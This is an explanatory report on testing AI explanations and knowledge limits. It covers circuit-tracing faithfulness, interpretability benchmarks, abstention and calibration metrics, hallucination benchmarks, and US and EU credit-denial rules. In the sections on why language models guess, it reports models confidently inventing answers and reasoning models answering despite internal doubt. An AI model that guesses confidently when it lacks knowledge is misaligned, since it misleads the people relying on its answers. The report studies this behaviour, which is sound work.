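A traced circuit is an explanation too, and someone has to check it. The main tools are ablation, which switches a component off or sets it to its average, and patching, which replaces its activity with the activity from a different prompt. To score a circuit, researchers ablate or patch everything outside it and see how much of the behavior survives:

faithfulness = [ m(circuit) − m(nothing) ] / [ m(whole model) − m(nothing) ]

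Here m is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer for the other prompt, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. If m is 5 for the whole model, 4 for the circuit and 1 for "nothing", faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.75.

Despite its name, this score is closer to a measure of surrogate fidelity, because a circuit can reproduce the model's output even if the model does not normally rely on that circuit.

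Ameisen and colleagues score their graphs for completeness, the share of the important inputs to each node that comes from identified sources rather than error terms. One example graph scored 0.80, and 0.61 on a stricter version that gives less partial credit. These scores measure how much of the substitute's computation the graph covers, not whether the original model works the same way. To test that, the researchers compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention, but errors grew quickly over later layers.

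The intervention tests are also easier to pass because the researchers usually pick the range of layers where an intervention has the largest effect. Their technique holds the model's activity fixed within that range, so some agreement with the graph is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

### Planted circuits

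The best way to check an explanation would be to test it on a model whose circuit is already known. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small language-model-style networks for this purpose. They start from a known circuit, usually a short program, and assign each of its steps to a part of a new network. During training, they repeatedly patch parts of the network to enforce two rules: patching an assigned part must change the output as patching the matching step would in the circuit, and patching any other part must leave the output unchanged. An earlier training method lacked the second rule, and its networks did some of their computation outside the planted circuit.

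Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits people had found by hand had not shown which was better. A faster method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, did about as well as ACDC.

The networks are tiny, and each does one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them will also fail on the largest models. That claim may be too strong, because training left these networks with unusually small gradients, and the researchers suspect this made some gradient-based methods perform worse.

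### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods across four tasks and five models, including one with a planted circuit. They measured each method's faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculated the average distance from a perfect 1. These are the distances for Llama-3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, where 0 is best:

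| Task | Random circuit | Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Working out who received an object in a sentence | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, with the answer in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The method did best overall and was nearly perfect on the two tasks that researchers had already studied most. But in the model with the planted circuit, it ranked a real connection above a false one only about 71% of the time, compared with 81% for the method that did best on that test. Reproducing a model's behavior seems easier than finding the connections responsible for it.

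Mueller and colleagues also tested whether models carry the one. Suppose a model is adding 17 and 25, and researchers replace the activity thought to record the carry with the corresponding activity from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If they have found the right activity, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best results matched such predictions 44% of the time for Gemma-2, which was no better than chance, and 65% for Llama-3.1. These results fit the finding that Haiku adds without carrying, but Haiku is a different model, and Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 may store the carry in a form that these methods can't detect.

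Mueller and colleagues found that the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than raw neurons for locating known concepts. This result is less favorable for circuit tracing because sparse autoencoders are closely related to transcoders, which the study did not test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants to a later competition improved on both parts of the benchmark, partly by combining methods and by allowing for more complicated ways of storing concepts.

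### Many circuits, one behavior

Even perfect scores may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is true and then ruling out that both are, or checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A".

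The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behavior perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

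As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this experiment had exactly one. Training a single network on several tasks reduced the number.

One reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. That is reasonable for an engineer fixing a bug, but less satisfactory for an auditor who has two incompatible accounts of a loan refusal, only one of which mentions the applicant's neighborhood.

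Results from 2026 suggest that the problem found in toy networks also occurs, at least in part, in language models. This weakens another reply, that toy networks are a poor guide to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over, but say that someone would have to show why. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits in large language models that barely overlap but can each perform the same task alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If that holds generally, explanations will be least certain for borderline cases. The paper also found that two kinds of ablation gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

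When a model has several working circuits, it may use more than one of them, just as high debt and a short credit history can each be enough for a lender to refuse a loan. An explanation that describes only one of those circuits would then be true but incomplete. However, a high faithfulness score can't distinguish this case from one in which the model normally uses a different circuit.

Circuits can also be too general. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined six tasks in five models. When they built circuits from large components, disabling a task's own circuit hurt accuracy on that task about as much as disabling another task's circuit did. Circuits built from single neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent within it.

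### One output or the whole system?

Under NIST's accuracy principle, an explanation can describe the reason for an output or the system's process. Most evidence from inside models is about single outputs. A graph backed by interventions can support the claim that a factor contributed to a given answer, but not that it was the only one.

Looking inside a model gives little support to descriptions of the system as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues found that connections that hold across all prompts are hard to understand, except in narrow areas such as addition. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) adds that a model may handle examples of the same task by different mechanisms, so a circuit that explains one loan refusal may not explain the next.

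Nearly all these tests require the model's weights, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can run them on open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for this, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes tests of the software on models with up to 14 billion weights. Training a transcoder takes the most computing power. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,844 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 9 billion weights, though researchers can then reuse the transcoder for any prompt.

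Only the developer of a closed model, or an auditor it gives access to, can run the tests. A bank that rents such a model can ask the vendor for traced examples, but it should also ask how many prompts the vendor tried. If the method works on about a quarter of prompts, the vendor can easily collect a few convincing graphs, but the bank can learn little from them about the explanations the vendor could not trace.

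## How can one test whether a system knows its limits?

Researchers give the system some cases it should answer and some it should decline. They then count how often it answers when it should have declined, and how often it declines when it would have been right.

NIST's bird classifier should decline to identify both apples and blurred birds, but the two cases need separate tests. A classifier that can only choose among bird species must divide all its confidence among them, so it may label an apple a robin with 99% confidence. A confidence threshold could therefore reject the blurred bird but accept the apple.

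Phillips and colleagues left tests of this principle out of their 2021 report, but statisticians and machine-learning researchers had studied parts of the problem for decades, mostly outside explainable AI.

### Explanations or safe operation?

NIST's text supports two readings of the Knowledge Limits principle, one of which is that it concerns explanations. Phillips and colleagues show it in a diagram as a property of explanations, and their discussion of risk refers to explanations that describe a system's limits. They also state that the four principles do not apply to a system's use during deployment. A tester who adopts this reading would examine what the system tells people about its limits.

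On the other reading, the principle is a rule for safe operation. Its definition is about when a system "operates", and its stated benefit is preventing "misleading, dangerous, or unjust outputs". Phillips and colleagues also cite the Federal Reserve, which lists using a model incorrectly or beyond its limits as one of the two main sources of model risk. A tester who reads the principle this way would examine what the system does, so a system that nobody can explain could pass.

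Which systems pass depends on whether the test measures safe operation or explanation. A bird classifier that silently rejects every picture of an apple operates safely but doesn't explain why it rejected them. One that replies "this may not be a bird, but my best guess is a robin" states its limits but answers anyway.

The definition emphasizes safe operation, which the standard measures test. But if a system gives a reason for declining to answer, evaluators also have to check that the reason is accurate. For example, if the classifier rejects a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar bird and reports that the image is blurry, its reason is false even if it was right to decline.

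### Detecting inputs from outside the domain

An out-of-domain detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks, for example by its distance from the training data, and the system refuses inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more apples but also refuses more birds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of outside inputs caught against the share of valid inputs wrongly refused. Researchers summarize it by the area under the curve:

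AUROC = P(outside input scores higher than valid input) + ½ P(they score the same)

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly picked outside input scores higher than a randomly picked valid one. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect detector. Suppose three valid inputs, all bird photographs, score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two outside inputs, both fruit photographs, score 0.5 and 0.9. The fruit scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

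This number depends heavily on which outside inputs the tester chose. Apples are easy to tell from birds. Bats and toy parrots are harder, and a detector that does well on apples may fail on them.

The AUROC also does not account for how rare outside inputs are. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 uploads are not birds, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly refuses 5% of birds. For every 100,000 uploads, it will refuse 95 non-birds and 4,995 birds, so about 98% of its refusals will be mistakes.

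### Answering only when confident

For inputs inside the domain, the question is whether the system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and researchers report two figures:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective error = wrong answers / questions answered

Suppose a system gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong when it answers all of them. With a threshold, it answers 700 and gets 35 of those wrong:

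| | Would be right | Would be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Withheld | 135 | 165 | 300 |
| All questions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 70%, and the error rate among answered questions falls from 20% to 5%. Withholding 300 answers at random would have left the error rate at about 20%, so the system's confidence is informative. But the threshold withheld 135 correct answers (about 17% of all correct answers) along with 165 wrong ones (82.5% of all errors).

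Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a withheld answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. The system scores 800 − 200k if it answers everything and 665 − 35k with the threshold, so the threshold helps only if k is greater than 135/165, or about 0.82. A film recommender should probably answer everything, while a lender that can pass doubtful applications to a loan officer should probably use the threshold.

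Neither the error rate nor the coverage means much alone. A system that answers only the easiest ten of 1,000 questions might make no errors, but its coverage is only 1%. Testers should therefore report the error rate at several levels of coverage. They should also report coverage for each group, because a lender's system could have 70% coverage overall and still withhold judgment on nearly everyone with a short credit history.

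### Calibration

A threshold of 90% is easier to justify if the system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. A system whose confidence matches its success rate is calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a weather forecaster, a comparison that goes back to A. P. Dawid (1982). When a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

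The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort N answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | share right in group b − average confidence in group b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. In the earlier example, the system was right on 95% of the 700 questions above the threshold and would have been right on 45% of the 300 below it. If its average confidence was 98% in the first group and 65% in the second, its ECE is 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.081. Real tests use more groups, and the number of groups can change the ECE.

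A system can be well calibrated and still abstain poorly. If the same system reported 80% confidence on every question, its ECE would be zero, because it gets 80% of them right, but no threshold could separate its errors from its correct answers. If it instead halved all its original confidence scores, it would be badly calibrated, but a threshold half as high would still withhold the same 300 questions.

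Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, such as "robin or thrush", instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. The developer chooses α, then takes n cases with known answers and scores how badly the true answer fits the model's output in each one. The cutoff is the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α) from the lowest, rounded up. With 999 cases and α = 10%, that is the 900th score. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff, and the system can abstain unless the set contains exactly one answer. This works with any model, though a poor model produces large sets. The guarantee assumes that the new case and the earlier ones are exchangeable, as they would be if drawn at random from the same population. Showing a bird classifier an apple breaks that assumption, and so does a recession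 that changes who applies for loans. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it can hold overall and fail for blurred pictures. Even with α = 10%, fewer than 90% of the single answers the system gives may be right.

### Why language models guess

A language model abstains by writing something like "I don't know", but it may fail to do so even when instructed to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

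"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes hallucination partly to how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and none from abstaining, so abstaining never scores better than guessing on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. A developer who trains a model to do well on such benchmarks is also training it to guess.

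Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. (For a target of 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

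Kalai and colleagues want this rule added to established benchmarks, because adding a few tests of hallucination (confident false statements) would not outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which varies with the application and the user. They argue from incentives and do not show how much a new scoring rule would change models' behavior.

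### Questions that have no good answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about the effect of training. It tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing questions that models should not answer outright. These include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing context or unclear intent, questions that depend on personal opinion, and questions about events after the model's training. In one, a dog owner asks how much medicine to give at a prescribed dose of 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say what the dog weighs.

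The study's main measure is recall, or how often the model abstained when it should have. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so the study also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to almost zero on a set of medical ones, and larger models in the Llama family did little better than small ones.

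Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, so differences in basic design cannot explain the drop. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. When the researchers let one reasoning model reason for longer, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

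The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a series of models with published versions from each stage of training. The models abstained less often after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument.

Reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. This failure would be easier to fix than an inability to recognize unsolvable problems. Kirichenko and colleagues found that instructions describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

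The finding about reasoning rests on two pairs of models, none of them current. A small language model classified which responses were abstentions, and its labels were correct in 88% of the cases that people checked. A response can count as an abstention if it communicates uncertainty or caveats, but NIST's principle is stricter and calls for the system not to provide a judgment.

### Results for current models

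Newer models have improved on at least one test that penalizes guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The instructions tell models to answer only if confident. With c correct answers, p partly correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, the two main measures are

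net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

In *AA-Omniscience*, a wrong answer cancels out a right one, equivalent to a confidence target of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. In November 2025 the best score was 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. By about September 2026, the top score on this version was 44, according to Artificial Analysis' results page.

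The hallucination rate is easy to misunderstand because its denominator leaves out correct answers. With the threshold, the hypothetical system gets 3.5% of all questions wrong and 5% of the questions it answers, but its hallucination rate is 35/335, or about 10%. Without the threshold, the system never abstains, so its hallucination rate would be 100% even though it is right 80% of the time.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose by 4 points. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement first gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, and that OpenAI changed it to 2% later that day. A hallucination rate is therefore of little use without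 the questions and formula used to calculate it.

MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the September results page, at 1%. It probably declined to answer almost every question, since a model that small is unlikely to be able to answer many correctly.

A model can also answer more questions correctly without getting better at abstaining when it would be wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% of all questions right, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. Its wrong answers also rose, from 22% to about 24% of the questions, so its net score stayed at about 43. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 similarly abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

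Artificial Analysis later removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the new version are not comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, from around the start of November 2026, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for net score and Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy. The published figures are enough to work out the rest, with some rounding:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
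|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partly right or unanswered | 37% | 10% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one. This assumes that both models would give the same answers under a different penalty. Carbon's pattern of answers is clearly better for advice on medicines or loans, where errors can do serious harm.

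These questions all have short, known answers, so they test whether a model abstains when it is unsure, but not whether it recognizes a question outside its domain.

### What is a general-purpose model designed for?

A bird classifier's domain is photographs of birds, but a chatbot's developer invites people to ask about almost anything, so a tester has no clear set of questions outside the chatbot's domain to try. In its Playbook, NIST tells organizations to expect people to repurpose widely deployed AI tools, and suggests that they review "off-label" uses and document which conditions and purposes count as off-label. A developer can do this for a product with one main purpose, but could never complete the list for a general-purpose model.

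Detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't solve this problem, because an unfamiliar question is not necessarily one the model should decline. A new logic puzzle may be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy for the model. A question about a private citizen's birthday looks ordinary, but the model may have no way to know the answer. Some limits also change over time. A model may be able to answer a question about the current mortgage rate on the day its training ends but not a month later.

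NIST's definition also covers cases that the system has not been approved to handle. A chatbot might be able to answer a question about a drug dose correctly, but the company that deploys it may not allow it to. Kirichenko and colleagues do not focus mainly on such refusals, because these refusals depend on policy rather than on whether the question has a definite answer. A benchmark of factual questions would count the same refusal as a failure to answer.

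A system can have a clear domain if its makers restrict it severely. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could avoid hallucinating entirely by saying "I don't know" to anything they don't cover. But people use a general-purpose model largely because it can handle questions that nobody listed in advance.

A company that builds a product on such a model can set narrower limits. A bank might limit its chatbot to questions about its own accounts and loans, then test it with requests just outside those limits, such as tax advice or another bank's mortgage terms. The bank's results would apply only to that chatbot, because another company could use the same model for tax advice.

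## What does a test against all four principles look like in practice?

A full test of a credit model would check whether denial letters give reasons, whether the people who read them understand those reasons, whether the reasons match how the model made its decision, and whether the model passes applications to a person when it should. Consumer credit is a good place to try this because a lender that gives a false reason for a denial can break the law.

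### The US duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for a denial, and Regulation B, which implements the act, requires those reasons to be specific. A lender can't just tell an applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. "The application did not satisfy our criteria" would therefore meet NIST's Explanation principle but not US law.

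*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of these rules, says that the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered and include every principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car counted against her, the lender must tell her, even if she can't see what it has to do with credit. Ticking the closest reason on a standard form isn't enough. Under the rules for the sample forms, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

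The law requires much less for meaningfulness. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how or why it mattered. The CFPB also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

Lenders may choose the principal reasons in several ways. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another is to compare them with the average for all applicants. These can give different answers, as in this made-up scorecard:

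| | Debt | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 10 |
| Average for people who just passed | 30 | 25 |
| Average for all applicants | 45 | 30 |
| Shortfall against people who just passed | 10 | **15** |
| Shortfall against all applicants | **25** | 20 |

Her main problem is her credit history by the first comparison and her debt by the second. With two factors, the lender can list both, but with dozens, the choice of comparison can determine which ones appear in the letter.

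### What US regulators have withdrawn

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB reminded lenders that rely on complex algorithms for credit decisions to "validate the accuracy" of any method they use to approximate such a model, but it did not specify how. The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) lists a 2023 circular on the sample forms among the 67 documents withdrawn.

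The duty to give accurate reasons remains, because it comes from the act and Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB did not question the content of the documents it withdrew. According to NCLC, the CFPB's amendments to Regulation B, in force since July 2026, made three major changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. One does affect the ZIP-code problem, because the CFPB now holds that ECOA does not cover neutral practices that happen to harm a protected group. Lenders therefore have less reason to look for such effects, though they must still name the ZIP code if it was a principal reason.

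Bank regulators have also replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk. The replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. It suggests "interpretability measures" as one way to check whether a model's design is sound, and describes identifying a model's limitations as part of good validation. It excludes generative AI and AI agents. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. US lenders have a binding duty to give accurate reasons, but none of these documents prescribes a test.

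### The European ruling

In the European Union, people have a right to information about the logic of some automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this right means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit and told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally.

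An expert appointed by a Vienna court listed what CK would need, including the formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to supply scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The court worried that without such a check, any company could give false information.

The CJEU ruled that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Sending them a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling them how much a change in their data would have changed the result may be enough, and this is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that invokes trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the disputed material to the authority or court,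 which decides how much the person may see.

The ruling combines meaningfulness with explanation accuracy. But it does not give CK a general right to everything she would need to verify the explanation herself, so an authority or court may have to check it in disputed cases. The right to an explanation also covers only decisions made solely by automated means. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, notes that under a 2023 ruling a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

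### Explanation tools on real lending data

Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested the kind of tools lenders use to find the reasons for a credit denial. They worked with the nonprofit FinRegLab, which published the first version in April 2022. They built four models to predict credit card default from credit bureau records. The two simple models were a logistic regression and a small neural network. The other two, a large neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, used 652 features each.

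Five technology companies and the researchers themselves applied nine tools, all versions of SHAP or LIME. Each tool named four features behind each of 3,000 rejections. With no ground truth available, the researchers tested fidelity in two ways. They looked for another applicant with similar values on the four features and checked whether the model would accept that person, which would suggest that something else had mattered. They also improved the four features and counted how many applicants the model would then approve. For comparison, they did the same with random features:

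| | SHAP | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complex models** | | | |
| Similar applicants accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Approved after improvement (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| **Logistic regression** | | | |
| Similar applicants accepted (lower is better) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Approved after improvement (higher is better) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The four tools in the SHAP column picked the features that most raised an applicant's predicted risk. Two other tools ranked features by the size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign, so they could also pick features that had helped the applicant. They did worse on the complex models, which accepted up to 24% of similar applicants. A lender that reports only that it "uses SHAP" leaves out how it ranked the features, which can affect the results.

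SHAP clearly did better than LIME on the complex models, but for logistic regression the two tests disagreed about which was better. Changing the four features picked out by even the best tool led to approval for only 15% of the applicants rejected by the complex models. Many applicants were far from the cutoff. Four features also seldom have a large effect in a model with 652, so four reasons can all be real and still account for little of the decision.

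Results also differed between tools. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of only 1.8 of their four features. Counting related features, such as different measures of late payment, as the same raised this to about 2.3.

Blattner and Spiess also tested usability, meaning whether a tool could find a realistic way for the applicant to qualify within a year. The suggested changes led to approval for 80% of applicants on average with logistic regression, but for only 36% with XGBoost and 27% with the large neural network. One tool reached 98% with XGBoost by suggesting an average of 235 changes per applicant. For about a third of applicants, the suggested changes shared no features with the reasons for the denial. A lender that wants to give both reasons and advice should therefore test them separately.

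No applicants took part in the study, so it contains no evidence on whether people would understand the reasons. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some features, so they couldn't test how lenders turn features into the phrases in a letter. An error at that step could make a letter false even if the tool had found the right features.

Organizations may have neglected applicants too. In a 2020 interview study, Umang Bhatt and colleagues found that most organizations using explanations did so to help their own engineers debug models, not to inform the people affected.

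### A test plan for one credit model

Suppose a lender wants to test a model whose denial letters give up to four reasons. It could run these tests:

| Principle | Test and measure | Threshold to choose and justify | What to record as unmeasured | Could an outsider repeat it without the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Read a sample of letters; share with specific reasons | Highest failure rate the sample must rule out | Denials missing from the records | Yes, with the letters |
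| Meaningful | Question people like the applicants; share of correct answers | Lowest acceptable share, overall and by group | What real applicants do after reading | Yes, with the letters and an answer key |
| Explanation accuracy | Correct the stated problems and rerun the model; share of the gap to approval closed | Smallest acceptable share | Whether other reasons would do equally well | No, but past decisions allow a weaker test |
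| Knowledge limits | Submit unsuitable applications; share passed to a person | Highest shares of missed cases and needless referrals | Whether denied applicants would have repaid | Partly, from records of referrals |

The hardest case for this plan is an applicant with both high debt and a short credit history, when either alone is enough for a denial.

**Explanation.** Software can check that every denial has a letter, but people have to judge whether the reasons are specific. If they read n randomly chosen letters and find no failures, the lender can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is about 1% for 300 letters and 0.1% for 3,000. Since the law requires reasons for every denial, a lender that stops at 300 should explain why. The applicant's letter passes if it lists "amount of debt" and "length of credit history".

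**Meaningful.** That letter could still mislead her into thinking that paying off the debt would be enough. To test this, the lender could show the letter to 200 people like its applicants and ask whether she would be approved if she paid off her debt and nothing else changed. Another 200 could read a version that adds the sentence "Either of these alone would have led to a denial." With groups of this size, each result has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If 45% answer correctly with the original letter and 80% with the extra sentence, the lender should add the sentence, although US law doesn't require it. The lender should set the pass mark according to the harm a misreading could cause, which here could be a second refusal after months of repayments.

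**Explanation accuracy.** The lender should start with the dry run that Zhou and colleagues recommend, using a test model that follows the debt-or-history rule. A tool that scores each factor by removing it alone would give both a zero and fail. The lender can then test the real model by replacing the problems named in each letter with acceptable values and calculating

gap closed = (risk before − risk after) / (risk before − cutoff)

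If an applicant's predicted risk of default falls from 22% to 13% and the cutoff is 10%, her stated reasons account for 9 of the 12 percentage points between her original risk and the cutoff, or 75% of the gap.

The lender should rerun the model with the stated problems corrected in every combination. For the applicant with two problems, only correcting both changes the decision, so both belong in the letter. If the letter had listed only her debt, correcting it would have left her denied, which would show that a reason was missing. If it had also listed her job, correcting that would not have changed the result in any combination. Four reasons have 15 combinations, so testing 1,000 letters with four reasons each takes 15,000 runs, which is little computation for a credit model.

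A letter can pass this test and still leave out a ZIP code that affected the decision, so the lender also has to vary the ZIP code and other sensitive factors the letter doesn't mention. It must decide which features to change together, since someone who pays off a credit card also uses less of her credit limit.

The threshold is the hardest part of the test to justify. If the lender required the stated reasons to close the whole gap, even the best tools in Blattner and Spiess's study would fail for most applicants scored by the complex models. The lender might instead require the reasons to close half the gap in 90% of letters, and to close more of it than random or closely related features would. A lender whose model can't meet that standard could group related features into broader reasons or use a simpler model. If a vendor doesn't allow the necessary runs, the lender should record that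 under Measure 1.1.

**Knowledge limits.** The lender could submit applications that the model was not designed for, such as a business loan entered on a consumer form or a credit file that mixes two people's records. The lender should count how many of these the system refers to a loan officer, and how many ordinary applications the system refers unnecessarily. It should also report coverage and error rates for ordinary applications.

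The error rate will be incomplete, because a lender never learns whether the people it denied would have repaid. Blattner and Spiess had no repayment outcome for 142,033 of the 312,715 people in their training data, mainly because applications were rejected. A lender could fill this gap by approving a small random sample of people it would normally deny, but it would probably lose money on those loans.

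A short credit history also gives the model less data, so the system might refer the applicant to a loan officer instead of denying her. If the score doesn't decide the application and the officer then denies her, the CFPB requires the letter to include reasons from both stages. Rerunning the model can't show whether the officer's reasons are accurate.

### What an outsider can check

An auditor who can't run the model can still learn something from past decisions, as the Vienna court's expert proposed. Suppose the lender denied people with high debt and a long history, denied people with low debt and a short history, and approved people with low debt and a long history. That pattern supports a letter that names both factors, but it doesn't prove that the model used them, since related factors could produce the same pattern.

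Getting the records may be the main obstacle. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note that outside auditors may lack access to critical data. Their process, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, relies on the system's data, models and test results, and on interviews with people ranging from its designers to those it affects. They tried it on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing assistance, and both trials depended on access to the organizations involved. Under the CJEU's ruling, a European authority or court can obtain protected information when a company cites secrecy to withhold an explanation, but a private auditor usually has to ask the lender.
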